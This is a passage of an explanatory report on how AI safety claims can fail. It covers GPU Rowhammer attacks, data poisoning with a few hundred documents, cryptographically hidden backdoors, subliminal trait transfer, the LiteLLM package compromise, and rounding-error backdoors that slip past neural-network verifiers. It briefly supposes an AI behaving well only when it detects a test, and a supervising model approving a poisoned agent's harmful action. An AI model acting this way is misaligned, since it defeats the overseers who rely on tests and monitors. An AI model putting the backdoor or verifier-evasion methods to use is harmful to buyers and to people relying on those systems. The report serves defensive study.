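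Tyagi and colleagues, by contrast, found forward faults among the most damaging and errors in the weights' gradients among the least. Part of the difference may be that they trained on 16 cards and averaged the gradients, which diluted one card's error, while Altenbernd and colleagues used a single card. But averaging does not help against every error, because a single infinite value makes the average infinite.

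### Detection and recovery

A standard safeguard skips a training step if the loss is infinite or not a valid number. In Tyagi and colleagues' tests, it allowed many training runs to recover when they would otherwise have crashed, but it cannot detect errors that leave the loss looking normal.

Altenbernd and colleagues watch for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes and repeat the training step when they find one. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, faults raised the loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. Monitoring added about 1% to the running time. Recovery may be harder in practice, because the simulation allowed no faults during the repeated step.

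The method did less well when Xia and colleagues tested it on faults they had simulated. It added 11% to 12% to the running time and removed only about 40% of the rise in perplexity from small faults. Their own system calculates the queries and keys twice, monitors other values for unusual sizes and rescales the gradients. It removed almost all of the rise and added 1.65% to the running time on one model and 6.76% on another. Xia and colleagues were comparing their own design with a rival's, so an independent test would be stronger evidence. Their system can also miss faults and still produce a good final model. In a separate test on one of the models, the monitoring caught only 7 of 48 small faults.

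It is uncertain how well these methods would work on real defects. Repeating a calculation exposes a fault that occurs only once, which is the kind Xia and colleagues simulated. If both calculations use the same circuit, however, a permanent defect can corrupt them in the same way, making it a common cause of both errors. Ma and colleagues tested another established check, adding checksums to matrix multiplications, on real faulty machines, and it did not detect the errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suspect that the faults in those machines were outside the matrix-multiplication circuits. If they are right, their own simulation does not cover those faults, because it puts faults only into matrix multiplications.

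The simulated faults were also more frequent than those in real training, and Altenbernd and colleagues describe their simulations as stress tests. Tyagi and colleagues say their conclusions are valid only if the simulated patterns match real defects. Ma and colleagues favour repeating part of the work on a different machine and comparing the results. This prevents the same faulty machine from producing both results, but it requires spare hardware.

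### Faults caused on purpose

An attacker can also make memory fail. In a Rowhammer attack, a program uses one part of a memory chip so intensively that bits flip in a neighbouring part that it has no permission to change. Researchers had known for years that ordinary computer memory had this weakness. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, producing eight bit flips on an Nvidia A6000.

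They used four of the flips against five well-known image classifiers. Two of the four hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either was enough to ruin a model. In the worst case, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.02%, which is worse than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The "up to 80%" in headlines refers to this fall, measured in percentage points. The other two flips hit digit bits and changed the average accuracy by at most 0.02 points. These are the worst results from 50 attempts with each flip, although about eight attempts were enough with one of the damaging flips.

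The attack required the attacker's program to share the card with the victim's, their data to be close together in memory, and error correction to be off. A customer who rents a whole card is not exposed to this version of the attack. Lin and colleagues produced no bit flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080, but they tested only four sections of memory on each and do not claim that these cards are immune.

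Nvidia responded in July 2025 by urging customers to switch on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, this takes up 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in Lin and colleagues' tests. They considered this acceptable because error correction fixes single bit flips, and all the flips they produced were single.

Nvidia's advice to use error correction worked for about a year. According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, a follow-up attack called GPUBreach could take over a whole computer, but error correction still stopped it. In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, which The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* calls the first such attack to defeat error correction on Nvidia cards. It flips several bits at once.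 A security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing capacity for research, lists four workstation cards on which the attack works, including the A6000.

Error correction gives partial protection against the Rowhammer attack GPUThor. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that on an A6000 with error correction on, the attack forced a reset about every two hours. A reset stops every program on the card, but it also reveals that something is wrong. In two cases, three bits flipped together and error correction produced a wrong value without reporting an error.

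Nvidia now recommends several measures together, which according to OSG include error correction, limits on which parts of the computer's main memory the card can reach, and closer control over who shares a card. Nvidia also recommends its data-centre products to customers who need more assurance. A driver update alone does not fix the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

### Accuracy and safety behaviour

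For the factory camera, accuracy and safety are closely linked, because a network that no longer recognises people will leave the press running. A language model might keep its accuracy and still become more willing to help with something dangerous. The studies described here measured loss, perplexity, accuracy and how often a damaged model agreed with an undamaged one, but none tested for that willingness. In one test, Xia and colleagues found that a model trained with small faults chose a different next token from the fault-free model about 6% of the time, but they did not examine whether any of the differences mattered for safety.

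A safety test of a finished model measures it with any damage that hardware faults did to its weights during training, but the test can't detect faults that occur later in the chip that runs the model.

The closest evidence that hardware faults can change a model's behaviour comes from deliberate attacks. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers flipped bits in a network's weights to plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. This shows that certain flips can change what a model does as well as how accurate it is. An attacker can search for those flips, but a worn-out chip would produce them only by chance.

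## Flawed upstream models and other third-party components

Anyone who supplies part of an AI system, or who tampers with a supplier's work, can plant a backdoor before the buyer receives the product. Suppliers also pass on unintended faults. In both cases, the buyer's safety claim depends on work that the buyer did not do and often cannot see.

### What a buyer can inspect

Few companies build a whole AI system themselves. The maker of the factory camera might license footage from a data company and start from an upstream model, a network that another organisation trained. The maker might also install a few hundred free software packages, rent computing power from a cloud provider and pay a laboratory to run its tests. Most of these suppliers have suppliers of their own.

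| Component | What the buyer can check | What the buyer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Samples, labels and stated sources, if it receives the data | The rest resembles the samples, and nobody altered it earlier |
| Upstream model | Its answers to test inputs, and its weights if the supplier releases them | The supplier trained it as described |
| Software packages | Source code, version numbers and checksums | The code nobody has read contains nothing harmful |
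| Computing services | Contracts, audit reports and the results that come back | The servers run the configuration that the buyer tested |
| Test environment | Its settings, if the buyer runs the tests | The supplier set it up as agreed |

A company that uses a closed model over the internet can only send it inputs and read the outputs. Downloading the weights lets a company look at every number in the model, but it can't tell what the model will do by looking at billions of numbers.

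AI companies reported in 2026 that some tests of their models were misconfigured and were not isolated from outside systems, though the companies had assumed they were. A supplier ran some of these tests. A buyer who reads only the results of such a test cannot detect the mistake.

### 250 poisoned documents

A language model first learns from an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Since anyone can publish a web page, anyone can try data poisoning, which means adding or changing training examples so that the model learns something its developer did not intend.

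In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they train on so much text. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

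They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

Every poisoned document began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended with several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. The team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was over 200 by the end of training for all four model sizes. With 100, the attack did not work reliably at any size.

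The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The larger model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text, but this did not protect it. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the larger model's data would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The gibberish produced in this experiment is a nuisance rather than a danger. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it without training the models any further. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect computer code or get round a model's safeguards.

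Developers also train a model further after pretraining, so that it answers questions helpfully and refuses harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive a realistic version of this training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. In a smaller experiment, they taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, and the speed depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training data. The study therefore does not support the claim that 250 web pages could make a commercial model dangerous.

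Souly and colleagues also tested one dangerous behaviour, at a later stage of training. They fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, on examples in which the model refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the team increased the clean examples for Llama from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the poisoned model refused as it should and scored about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned model.

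To do this, an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data. Developers do not usually collect this data from the open web, but they often get it from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate a contractor, but that there is less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to tamper with the web.

Getting the poison into the data may be the attacker's main difficulty in pretraining too. Anthropic argues that the exact number of documents matters little, since an attacker who could guarantee that one page is included could make it longer. The study gives some reason to doubt this. When the team put more poisoned examples in each training step, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor, possibly because it has to be trained on the pattern in many separate steps. One long page may therefore be less effective than 250 short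 ones.

### Backdoors that the buyer cannot find

A supplier who trains the whole model has much more power over it than a stranger who publishes web pages. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back and finds that it is accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few small details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants.

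One way to build such a backdoor uses a digital signature, which only the owner of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The dishonest company adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier, which then treats the small details of each application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it gives the answer it would have given without the check.

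The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two versions differ. Testing a billion applications instead of a thousand would make no practical difference. The method works on any classifier, but the proof applies only if the bank can query the classifier but not look inside it. A bank that could read the network might notice the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a backdoor that a bank could not detect even with the model's weights and all the training data. Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data, but it replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. Only someone who knows the pattern can use the backdoor, and the numbers look random to everyone else. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two simple kinds of model,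 one of them a network with a single hidden layer. They left open whether such a backdoor is possible with other popular training methods.

Both results rely on the cryptographic assumption that certain problems have no efficient solution. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can find the backdoor, and "efficient" means that the running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The signature backdoor relies on the difficulty of forging a signature, and the random-number backdoors rely on problems that include finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers have good reason to believe that these problems are hard, since many people have tried and failed to solve them efficiently, but nobody has proved it. If someone found a fast method for one of them, the theorem that relies on it would no longer apply, although the backdoor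 might still be difficult to find.

The theorem shows what a dishonest trainer could do, but it is not evidence that any supplier has done it. The bank still cannot conclude from a clean inspection that an untrusted supplier's model has no backdoor. It needs some reason to trust the way the supplier trained the model.

A backdoor planted only through poisoned data cannot be hidden this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter the model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker has to teach the model, by example alone, a rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and obtain the same rule, so the attacker cannot teach a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9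 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective.

This result offers limited reassurance because the defender needs full access to the model and a set of inputs known to set off the backdoor. Kaneko expects these inputs to come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an incident, so a buyer who suspects nothing would not have them. The proof also covers only working out the rule for the trigger, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

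### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to disable a backdoor that it cannot detect. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that this is sometimes provably possible, using ideas related to a property called random self-reducibility. A simple case shows how the property helps. Suppose a model calculates a function f, and the correct answers obey the rule

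f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

for every number r. An attacker chooses an input x that triggers the backdoor. Instead of giving the model x, the buyer draws r at random, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts.

If the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, x + r and r are each equally likely to be any possible input, so the attacker can't control what the model receives. If the model is wrong on 1 input in 1,000, each query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong answer, so the result is wrong at most 2 times in 1,000, whichever x the attacker picked.

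The buyer can use this method without the weights or any idea of what the trigger looks like, but has to know beforehand how the correct answers are mathematically related. Nobody knows an equation that links one loan applicant's chance of repaying to another's, or one photograph of a factory floor to the next. The result shows that some undetectable backdoors can be neutralized, but the method does not work for most commercial models.

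### Traits that pass through number sequences

Developers often train one model, called the student, on text written by another, called the teacher. Research on an effect called subliminal learning suggests that buyers of such text may not always protect the student by reading the text first and removing anything suspicious.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats. They then give it an unrelated task, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and fine-tune the student on its answers. When they ask the student about topics related to the trait, it often shares the teacher's preference, although it was fine-tuned only on numbers.

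This seems to happen because the instruction slightly shifts the teacher's internal calculations, which changes some of the numbers it writes. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift. The paper also cites an earlier finding that the effect depends mostly on a few positions in the text, where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Hiding these positions from the student removes most of the effect. A buyer who doesn't know which trait to look for would find these positions hard to identify, because finding them requires comparing teachers.

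Researchers observe the effect most consistently when teacher and student come from the same base model, which at first appeared to be a requirement. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that it can also occur between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. Transfer between two different models can be stronger in one direction than in the other. Choosing a student from another model family therefore reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

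Most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences for animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that the usual experiment cannot distinguish a student that prefers owls from one that is just more likely to mention them, because the teachers always favour the animal being tested. The paper also cites work in which a backdoor passed from teacher to student, which is more relevant to safety. However, the researchers in these experiments chose the trait and deliberately gave it to the teacher, so the results do not show how often unwanted traits spread between commercial models.

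Defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes one that combines several datasets for the same task so that a trait carried by a minority of them does not appear in the output. This does not stop a student from learning the trait from any single dataset, and it would not help if all the datasets came from one teacher.

### The LiteLLM compromise

Software packages are easier to inspect than models because programmers can read the code, but the attack on LiteLLM in March 2026 shows how little time they may have to do so. LiteLLM is a free library that connects applications to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers usually get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public store of Python software. It is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

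The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to look for weaknesses in their code. Their build system automatically fetched the scanner's latest version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, explain that a compromised version of Trivy could read the passwords stored in the same system, including the credentials for publishing new versions of LiteLLM. On 24 March, the attackers used those credentials to upload two versions of their own, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The public source code on GitHub stayed clean, so a programmer who read it there would have found nothing wrong.

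Both versions contained a program that collected passwords, cloud access keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. In 1.82.7 it ran only if an application loaded the part of LiteLLM that acts as a gateway. In 1.82.8 the attackers added a file that Python runs every time it starts. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* concludes that installing that version with the standard tool was enough to run the program, because the tool uses Python.

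The published accounts disagree about how long the two versions were available.

| Account | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not stated |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) and FutureSearch both put the start of the incident at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch and PyPI disagree mostly about how long it lasted, since their figures imply similar download rates, about 1,000 a minute for FutureSearch and 800 for PyPI. PyPI operates the store, which is a reason to prefer its figures, but the accounts do not explain the difference. LiteLLM itself uses a period much longer than 40 minutes, telling anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their systems.

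The number of downloads also differs from the number of victims. An automated build system may download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on a machine that never loaded the gateway. But one download can expose a whole company if the machine holds the company's cloud keys.

Many developers who never chose LiteLLM were at risk because other packages install it automatically. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have allowed the malicious versions to be installed. Those figures exclude packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were safe because it specifies exact versions of the software it includes.

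Mercor was the first company to confirm officially that it was a victim, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026). Mercor recruits experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). An extortion group claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to unconfirmed reports, this might include datasets belonging to Mercor's customers.

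The known harm is theft, and there is no mention in these accounts of the attackers altering a model or its training data. But a program that can read every password on a machine can often change the files there too. A flaw in a scanner led to a flaw in a library, which led to a breach at a data supplier that serves several competing AI developers. A safety assessor at one of those developers would have had little reason to examine the scanner.

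### How far the remedies reach

The simplest defence against a bad package is to stop installing new versions automatically. A lock file lists the exact version of every package an application uses, along with a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the package. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations did not restrict the version and fetched the newest one. It also recommends waiting before installing new releases. An installer that skipped every release less than three days old would have avoided both malicious versions, which were available for a few hours at most.

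A waiting period works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the earliest 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. FutureSearch says the malware became visible because a programming mistake made it start endless copies of itself. More careful attackers might go unnoticed for longer than three days. Waiting also delays urgent repairs, so PyPI advises developers to make exceptions for security updates.

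Checksums and signatures show that a file is the one its publisher released. A checksum alone would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers published through the project's own account and PyPI would have supplied a matching checksum for the malicious file. A signature helps if the attackers cannot reach the signing key. LiteLLM has since begun signing its container images and separating security scanning from publishing. It is also replacing its permanent publishing passwords with short-lived ones tied to an approved release process. FutureSearch claims that this change would have prevented the attack. It would have made the stolen password useless, but attackers who took over the release process could still have published malicious files.

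A buyer can learn even less about a model from its signature. If the bank's supplier planted a backdoor during training, its signature on the finished file would still be valid. A provenance record, which lists where the data, software and weights came from, lets a buyer quickly find out whether a product contains a component that has turned out to be faulty. But it doesn't reveal unknown faults, and the buyer usually has to trust the supplier that the record is accurate.

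Provenance is stronger if the supplier can prove what it did. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss how a trainer could prove mathematically that it ran an agreed procedure. The buyer would have to supply the random numbers or be sure of their source, because otherwise the supplier could hide a backdoor in them. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The approach suits a buyer who is only renting computing power. If the supplier also designs the procedure, a proof that it followed the procedure gives the buyer much less assurance.

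Retraining on clean data weakened the German backdoor in the poisoning study, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoors can survive it. They left open whether the backdoors hidden in random numbers can also survive. They also considered adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the small changes that activate a backdoor. But the buyer has to know how large those changes can be to choose the amount of noise, and a supplier who knows the amount can design the backdoor to withstand it. A buyer could instead train its own model from scratch, at great expense, but it would still need data, software and chips from others.

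Contracts can require a supplier to report incidents, announce changes, name its own suppliers and permit audits. A hospital whose contract required notice of every configuration change would at least know when to repeat its tests. But a supplier can report only what it knows. A data company might promise clean data in good faith, unaware that its contractor is dishonest. Compensation after an accident also does not make the accident less likely.

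### Two products with one upstream model

Buying from a second supplier can help with many of these problems, because two products are unlikely to fail at the same moment for unrelated reasons. Suppose the factory installs a second camera from a different manufacturer, and either camera can stop the press. If each camera misses one in 1,000 people who enter, and the misses are independent, both cameras miss one in a million.

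However, the two manufacturers may have started from the same upstream model. Each fine-tuned it on its own footage and put it in its own casing, so the products look unrelated. If the upstream model never learned to recognise a crouching person, and neither manufacturer's fine-tuning corrected this, both cameras will miss the same worker, with the upstream model as the common cause.

Even a small overlap matters. Let p be the chance that one camera misses a person, and let s be the share of its misses that come from the upstream model. Assume that an upstream fault always affects both cameras and that all other misses are independent. The chance that both miss is then approximately

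s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

With p at 1 in 1,000, this gives the following results.

| Share of misses due to the upstream model | Chance that both cameras miss |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

If only a tenth of the misses share an origin, the pair fails about a hundred times as often as a calculation assuming independence suggests. The formula overestimates the risk if fine-tuning repairs the fault in one of the cameras. The manufacturers could estimate the overlap by testing both cameras on the same people and counting how often both miss the same person. This would work for crouching workers but not for a secret trigger, which a test would be very unlikely to include.

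The same difficulty arises when a company uses one language model to approve the actions of an agent that runs on another. If both models derive from the same poisoned upstream model, a trigger in an email could make the agent take a harmful action and the supervising model approve it. Two student models trained on text from the same teacher model could also share a trait, even if the companies that trained them had no contact.

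A buyer can ask both suppliers which upstream model they use, and a refusal to answer is a reason not to count the products as independent. Different upstream models are better than a shared one, but they may still have learned from the same public web pages. In the poisoning study, 250 poisoned documents were enough to affect every size of model tested, so one set of pages could in principle affect several developers who collected it. Two cameras might also depend on the same software library or the same faulty batch of chips. For the press, the pressure mat is a better second safeguard than another camera because it detects weight and needs no trained model.

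## Mathematical proof: verified neural networks and what their proofs leave out

Tests can reveal a hidden trigger only if someone tries it. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those nobody thought of, so it is the strongest kind of guarantee a developer can offer. Researchers have written programs, called verifiers, that construct such proofs for neural networks. But the proofs treat the network as pure mathematics, and leave out the chip that runs it in a factory and the people nearby.

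### A proof about a very small network

Suppose the factory camera reduced each frame to two brightness readings, a and b, both between 0 and 1. A tiny network turns them into a score y, replacing negative values with 0 along the way:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, a + b − 0.5)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

The relay cuts the power to the press whenever y is above 0. When someone in a bright jacket crosses the yellow line, a is between 0.6 and 0.8 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3. The manufacturer wants to prove that the press stops for every pair of readings in these ranges.

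An engineer could test a few thousand pairs of readings. Interval arithmetic handles the whole range in one calculation. The smallest possible value of a − b is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the largest is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so h₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7. In the same way, h₂ is between 0.2 and 0.6. The score is lowest if h₁ is as small as possible and h₂ as large as possible, which gives

2 × 0.3 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.1

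The score is therefore at least 0.1, and the press stops for every pair of readings in the range.

If b can go up to 0.35, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.05, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.15. The bound is too low because h₁ is smallest when a is 0.6 and h₂ is largest when a is 0.8, and a cannot be both at once. Splitting the range of a at 0.7 and bounding each half separately gives lower bounds of 0.05 and 0.15, which completes the proof.

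A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete. Complete verifiers exist, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

An early test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had trained a set of small networks to advise a turn based on the position and speed of a nearby aircraft. In 2017, researchers used a verifier called Reluplex to prove, for instance, that one network advises a sharp right turn whenever another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. They had to define "close" and "from the left" as exact ranges of distance and angle, like the ranges of a and b.

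For image classifiers, researchers usually prove robustness, which means that the network's answer for a given image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. This is a narrow property. If the network wrongly labels a picture of a crouching worker "clear", a verifier may well prove that it will keep giving that label under every such change. The proof also covers only pictures almost identical to the original, so it will not cover a picture of the next worker.

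### Why the order of a sum matters

The proof about the tiny network used exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers they cannot store exactly. Single precision, the common 32-bit number format, can store every whole number up to 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 still gives 16,777,216. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, can store 16,777,217.

| Sum, calculated from left to right | Single precision | Double precision |
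|---|---|---|
| 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| 16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

On paper, both sums equal 1. In single precision, the answer depends on the order.

Each unit of a neural network adds up many products, and a graphics card splits this work among many small processors. The order of the additions can depend on the card, the software library and how many images the card processes at once. Changing the order can change the total, usually by a very small amount. Such differences could not make the tiny network's minimum of 0.1 negative, but they can change the answer when a score is very close to the limit.

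### Inputs that broke verified properties

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, deliberately looked for such scores. They trained one small network on handwritten digits and another on colour photographs, and checked both for robustness with a complete verifier called MIPVerify. It proved robustness for 94.63% of the digits but only 44.73% of the photographs, even though the allowed change was much smaller for the photographs.

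They darkened an image that had passed until it only just passed. They then used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a different answer. After that, they made random changes to the pixels, each of about 0.0000002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and kept those that brought the network closer still. If rounding error pushed the score over the limit, they had found an image that the verifier had ruled out.

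They tried this on 32 images from each collection, with five standard ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least one for each of the five ways. It worked most often, in 32 of 64 cases, with a shortcut that runs faster but rounds less accurately.

Jia and Rinard had adjusted every image until the verifier only just passed it, and few images would be that close to failing in ordinary use. Their 82 successes therefore do not mean that a quarter of verified images are unsafe. But an attacker can adjust images in the same way, and a proof of robustness is supposed to hold against attackers.

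Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a margin, such as proving that changes of up to 0.1 are harmless but promising only 0.09999, does not provide a guarantee, because the verifier's error may be much larger than the margin for some networks, and an attacker who designs the network can increase that error. They did find that looser bounds can help. An incomplete verifier called CROWN passed 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened versions, so the attack on existing networks had nothing to exploit, and they had to build a network specially to fool CROWN.

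### Sound on paper and sound in use

Some verifiers account for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact answer always lies between them. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proved that this is not enough, because the deployed network does not compute the exact answer.

The two sums in the table show how this can happen. A verifier that adds in the second order correctly computes the exact result, 1. A computer that adds the same numbers in the first order, in single precision, gets 0, which is outside the verified range, so the verifier is sound for exact arithmetic but not for that computer.

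Szász and colleagues exploited the difference by hiding sums of this kind in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The computer that runs the network triggers this backdoor, whatever the input. One version classified 98.11% of digits correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of addition. On one graphics card with one software library, it classified 0.11% of digits correctly when the card processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

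They tested eight verifiers, some in more than one set-up, making ten set-ups in all.

| What triggers the backdoor | Set-ups that missed it | Whether it worked in practice |
|---|---|---|
| A different precision | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 0 of 10 | In 5 of 8 computing environments |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 | In 1 of 8 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 | In none of 8 |

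Every verifier missed at least one working backdoor. Four set-ups caught the harder version, but Szász and colleagues attributed this to luck because they had proved that those methods are not guaranteed to catch it.

All these networks were built maliciously, so the experiment does not show how often rounding matters in networks built without malicious intent. A buyer who ran a few dozen test images on the real computer would also have noticed that accuracy was close to zero. However, the same technique can produce any behaviour the attacker wants, including behaviour that a short test would not reveal.

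The problem is easier if the developer controls the computer. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic bounds the deployed network's output when the order and precision of the calculation are fixed and the verifier follows them exactly. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting the network to coarse steps larger than any possible rounding error, so that a final rounding removes the error. They add that researchers know less about how to train such networks well.

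A new graphics card or larger batches of frames may require a new proof, and every such proof assumes that the chip adds correctly.

### The case for Guaranteed Safe AI

A proof that holds on the real chip still covers only a network's numerical inputs and outputs. To show that nobody gets hurt, the manufacturer has to connect those numbers to events on the factory floor. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to do this for AI systems in general, including future ones much more capable than a camera.

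They argue that testing will not be enough for such systems, partly because an AI system might behave well only when it detects a test and because people may change their behavior around a new system. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory of structures.

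The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the press, the specification might be that nobody reaches it while it is moving. The world model might assume that people walk at 2 metres per second at most, that the yellow line is 1.5 metres from the press, and that the press stops within 0.6 seconds of someone crossing the line. A person can cover at most 1.2 metres in that time, so the specification holds. Someone who runs at 3 metres per second can cover 1.8 metres and reach the press before it stops. The proof would be correct, but the worker could still be injured because the world model left out running.

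The model in this example allows every path up to a certain speed, rather than predicting where anyone will go. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, which they think may be too complicated for a model that is both accurate and understandable. The verifier has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour the model allows.

They do not insist on certainty. A guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, but it can also be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes more accurate with more computation. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

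(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, a proof covering 10,000 steps holds with at least 99% probability. But someone has to estimate ε, and for a model of human behaviour that estimate is likely to be a judgement, like the 1% doubt about the camera's assumptions.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Critics doubt that anyone can build adequate world models for the dangers that matter most. Engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. To prove that a newly designed virus is harmless, a verifier would need something like a model of a whole human body over several years and detailed measurements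 of the body at the start. Even if someone proved that a machine is safe, its buyer would still have to establish that the delivered machine matches the one in the proof.

Supporters reply that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary machines, because they can design a machine so that its safety is provable and choose a specification that doesn't require a model of the human body. For example, a DNA synthesiser could come with a proof that it will never produce a sequence on a list of known pathogens. Engineering disciplines already have well-tested models and design rules to build on, and supporters expect AI systems to make proofs much easier to write.

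The critics' examples do not refute these narrower proposals, but a narrower specification also rules out less harm. The synthesiser's proof would not cover a dangerous virus missing from the list. Making proofs easier to produce will not be enough either, because the hardest part is often deciding what the proof should assume about the world.

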